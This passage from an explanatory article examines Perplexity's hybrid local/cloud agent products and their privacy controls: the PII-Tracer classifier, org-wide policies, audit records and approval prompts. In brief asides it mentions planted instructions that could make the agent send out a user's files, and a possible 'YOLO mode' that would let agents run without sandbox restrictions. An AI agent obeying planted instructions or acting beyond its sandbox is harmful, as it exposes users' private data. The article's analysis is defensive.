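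In a third demonstration, the founder of a pottery shop started a marketing analysis from her iPhone in a car. The agent asked permission to connect to the Mac in her studio, where a subagent processed her customer interviews and revenue figures. Perplexity says the source files stayed on the Mac, which is possible in this arrangement, but at least the analysis has to leave the Mac if she reads it on her phone.

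### What the enterprise opt-in settles

Nuñez reports that companies get Hybrid Compute only if they opt in. This does very little to address the consultants' complaint in August that an employer couldn't stop its staff from approving transfers, because the company is opting in to local processing. Personal Computer, the product that Hybrid Compute extends, already did most of its AI work in the cloud. If Owen Tsai's accounting firm declines the new feature but keeps the Mac app, Tsai loses the option of keeping Pellow's papers on his Mac, and the app continues to use the cloud.

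Perplexity also lets administrators set a single sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and audit a full record of what leaves each device.

How much the policy helps depends on what it controls. If it forces flagged material to stay on the Mac, Tsai cannot upload it, and the firm has the kind of control the consultants asked for. If it only sets how readily the classifier flags material, Tsai still chooses between splitting the task and uploading everything. A compliance officer would want the stricter policy, but Nuñez's account is consistent with either version.

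Even the stricter version would apply only to what the classifier finds. The firm could forbid Tsai to upload flagged files, but it couldn't be sure in advance which of Pellow's papers would be flagged. A single policy would also hold staff who write the firm's newsletter to the same rule as staff who prepare tax returns, so the firm would have to either interrupt the newsletter staff needlessly or set a weaker rule for the returns.

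The firm can use the audit record only after a transfer, when it's too late to prevent it. Contract terms may do more to limit the damage. Staff said enterprise contracts can include zero data retention, which normally means that the provider doesn't store the text after answering. Pellow, on a personal plan, has less protection. When Nuñez pressed the company on how it uses usage data in training, Staff pointed to an incognito mode and an opt-out setting. A spokesperson said Perplexity was "not using it for post training" and promised to give details later about non-enterprise accounts.

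Companies may also worry that two of the three local models on offer derive from Alibaba's Qwen. Staff replied that anyone can examine an open-weight model and that a model running on a Mac sends nothing to a provider abroad. That addresses where the data goes, but the model could still behave badly in a situation nobody tested. Any model carries that risk, and the sandbox is meant to limit it.

### How PII-Tracer labels text

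Perplexity's classifier, PII-Tracer, is named after the abbreviation for personally identifiable information. It has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for the model that runs Portable Computer. It needs about 1.2GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so a computer can run it alongside a much larger model.

PII-Tracer labels text rather than generating it, giving each token one of 37 labels. OpenAI built a comparable classifier, Privacy Filter, in two steps, according to its model card. OpenAI first trained a model to predict the next token, as it would for a chatbot, and then converted it to read in both directions and label a whole passage in one pass. Reading in both directions helps with a word like "April", which may be a month or a woman's first name depending on what follows it.

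One label normally stands for ordinary text, and each of the others combines a type of detail with a position, such as "a name starts here" or "a name continues here". The total of 37 labels would fit 18 types with two positions each, or nine types with four.

Take the sentence "Ask Ruth Pellow about fees", treat each word as one token, and reduce the labels to three. The model might assign these invented probabilities:

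| Word | Ordinary text | Name starts | Name continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ruth | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pellow | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| about | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| fees | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the software took the most likely label for each word, "Ruth" would count as ordinary text and "Pellow" as the continuation of a name that never started. Constrained decoding forbids such sequences and picks the permitted sequence whose probabilities have the highest product. "Ask", "about" and "fees" are ordinary text in any likely sequence, so only "Ruth" and "Pellow" affect the choice. Treating both as ordinary text gives 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, while starting a name at "Ruth" and continuing it at "Pellow" gives 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315. The software marks the full name because the strong evidence on the surname outweighs the weak evidence on the first name.

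With 37 labels, five tokens allow about 69 million sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It moves through the text from left to right and, for each possible label of the current token, keeps only the best permitted sequence ending in that label. Each new token takes at most 37 × 37 = 1,369 comparisons, so a text twice as long takes about twice as much work.

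The classifier can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so it reads long documents in overlapping sections called sliding windows. If each window held 1,000 tokens and a new one started every 800, an account number cut in two at the end of the first window would appear whole in the second. Overlap doesn't help when the relevant context is far away. A letter may introduce Pellow by her full name on page 1 and call her "R.P." on page 30, where nothing nearby shows that the initials belong to a person.

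### What 79.4% recall means

PII-Tracer has a reported recall of 79.4% on recurring identifiers, meaning it finds 79.4% of the personal details that come up more than once. The reported figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is 57.0%.

It makes sense that a tiny model would beat a frontier model here, because it only has to learn this one task. But the figures appear to be Perplexity's own, and a general model's performance depends partly on the tester's instructions. The rate may also vary with the type of document, since a classifier that does well on typed emails may do worse on the jumbled text that software extracts from a scanned 1099.

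Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so software that marked every word as personal would reach 100% recall but be useless. The missing figure is precision, the share of flags that are correct.

Whether 79.4% is good enough depends on what the software does when the classifier flags something. Suppose a brokerage statement contains five recurring identifiers, and the classifier has a 79.4% chance of catching each one independently. It would catch at least one 99.96% of the time, so it would almost always raise an alarm about the file. But it would catch all five only 32% of the time, so if the software deleted the flagged details and sent the rest, the text would still contain at least one identifier about two times in three.

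In practice, misses tend to cluster, for instance when a whole document has an unusual layout, so the chance of an alarm is probably somewhat lower than that and the chance of catching everything somewhat higher. The difference is still large enough to favour holding back whole files, as Hybrid Compute does, over deleting the names and uploading the rest, which would be much riskier with the same classifier.

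The 79.4% can't be assumed to apply to Portable Computer, because it isn't clear that Portable Computer uses PII-Tracer. Bonifacic writes that Perplexity trained a new classifier as part of the September release, and Staff described one built into the Mac app. Portable Computer already had a classifier a week earlier. The two products probably share a model, since Perplexity could easily have put the same small model into both and it would be odd to develop two at once for nearly the same job, but this is an inference from the timing.

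### Confidential text with nothing personal in it

The sentence "The board will offer 40% above the share price on Monday" contains no name, address or account number, but a thief could still make a fortune from it. The same problem arises with the source code of a trading program, which may be the most valuable thing a company owns. Nuñez lists "secrets" among the things the Privacy Gate scans for, probably meaning passwords and access keys. The gate might therefore catch a password that a programmer left in the code but let the code itself through.

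More training on personal information wouldn't solve this, because the offer's confidentiality doesn't depend on its wording. The same sentence stops being confidential on Tuesday, when it appears in the newspapers. A classifier that reads only the text can't determine who has already heard the news. The company does know, and can use a cruder rule, such as keeping everything in the mergers folder on the Mac regardless of content. Users can do something similar by hand when they review the files to hold back.

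The opposite mistake is to withhold a personal detail that the question depends on. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests software that masks personal details before a language model receives them. It separately scores how well the software finds the personal details in a text and how well it decides which of them the user's question needs. The researchers also had five participants judge each of 500 examples from the test.

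PII-Tracer's labels help only with the first of those abilities. If Pellow asks which tax allowances she can claim at 66, her name and age are both personal, but only her age is needed for a useful answer. In Perplexity's products, the model that writes the question or the user who approves it has to decide which personal details are needed.

Labels on single messages also don't show what several messages reveal together, as with Pellow's morning question about a fund and her afternoon question about divorce. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) proposes software that sits between the user and the model and records the fragments of personal information in a conversation and which participant each one came from. It could warn Pellow about the combination before she sent the second question, but it would have to store a growing file of her personal details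 somewhere safe.

### The local-first mode of October

In August, Tom's Guide reported that Perplexity planned a Windows version of Portable Computer for September and had announced nothing for macOS. On 20 October, eight weeks after the launch, Perplexity added a local-first mode to its Mac app, in which both the model and the agent run on the Mac. Hall (2026) reports in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* that planning, reasoning and file processing can take place on the Mac, and that files reach the cloud only when the user approves.

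This is the Portable Computer arrangement with a different name and different models. Voorhees lists Qwen 3.6 and PPLX Pro, Perplexity's further-trained version of it. Nicolas (2026), in *Perplexity Computer*, explains that once users download a model and select the local mode, the agent can work with apps such as Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers if they grant access. Pellow's messages contain other people's private information as well as her own, so each approval matters more when the agent can read her whole Messages archive than when it can read only a tax folder.

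All three reports say that nothing goes to the cloud without permission, but they are less exact about how long a permission lasts. In Portable Computer, an approval covers one transfer, and the user sees the outgoing text. Nicolas writes that users who need current information or online services can expressly allow cloud access, which makes more than 15 outside models available. This could mean a prompt for each step or a switch that stays on. If it is a switch, the permission Pellow gave to look up a fund's fees might also cover a later question about her divorce.

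The October accounts are clearer about web searches than those from August. Voorhees lists browsing and using online apps among the actions the agent needs the user's permission to take.

| | Portable Computer (August) | Hybrid Compute (September) | Local-first mode (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a task starts | On the user's PC | In the cloud | On the Mac |
| When the user decides | At each step that needs help | Near the start, when the classifier flags something | When the task needs the cloud |
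| What the user can check | The outgoing text | The files to hold back | Not specified in the launch reports |
| What happens without approval | The local model carries on alone | Flagged files stay on the Mac, and the rest uses the cloud | The work stays on the Mac |
| Memory | At least 24GB on the graphics card | 32GB recommended | 36GB recommended |

The Mac mode works offline, so cautious users can protect their files without relying on a prompt. Pellow can turn off her Wi-Fi before the agent reads the folder and stay offline until it finishes the report. While the Mac is disconnected, neither a mistaken click nor a planted instruction can send her papers anywhere. An app could in principle store text and send it when she reconnects.

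A reader of Nicolas's article made the related objection that a Mac is normally online, so local processing alone doesn't prevent data from leaving. Another reader recommended Little Snitch, a program that shows which outside addresses each app contacts and lets the user block them. It gives someone without an IT department a workable version of the network block a company would use.

### Windows, administrators and what remained open in December

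Nvidia said on 3 September that Windows support for Portable Computer was coming soon. The Windows version arrived in mid-September, as planned, and by late October Perplexity had local agents for Linux, Windows and Macs.

Perplexity introduced the organisation-wide policy and the audit record with Hybrid Compute on the Mac. It isn't clear whether it had extended them to Portable Computer or to the local-first mode by early December. Tsai's firm would need to ask about this before buying. If the policy covers only the Macs in the front office, an employee's approval may still be enough to allow cloud use on a DGX Spark in the back room.

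It is also unclear whether Perplexity had changed the wording or layout of Portable Computer's prompt by then. Staff hinted at a more important change. When Apple's built-in sandbox blocks an agent's action on the Mac, the app asks the user for permission. Perplexity didn't allow what programmers call "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without such restrictions, but Staff told reporters it wouldn't be surprising if "certain people" got it at some point. Developers would probably welcome that, but employers would need to lock another setting.

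The launch reports are a poor guide to faults because much of what they describe comes from Perplexity's own demonstrations. The MacStories reporter watched the lawyer, the analyst and the shop owner get their results but had not yet tried Hybrid Compute. A demonstration can show that the split works on files the company picked. To measure how often the system mistakenly sends a private page to the cloud, a tester would need to run the agent on a folder Perplexity has never seen and record everything the Mac sends.
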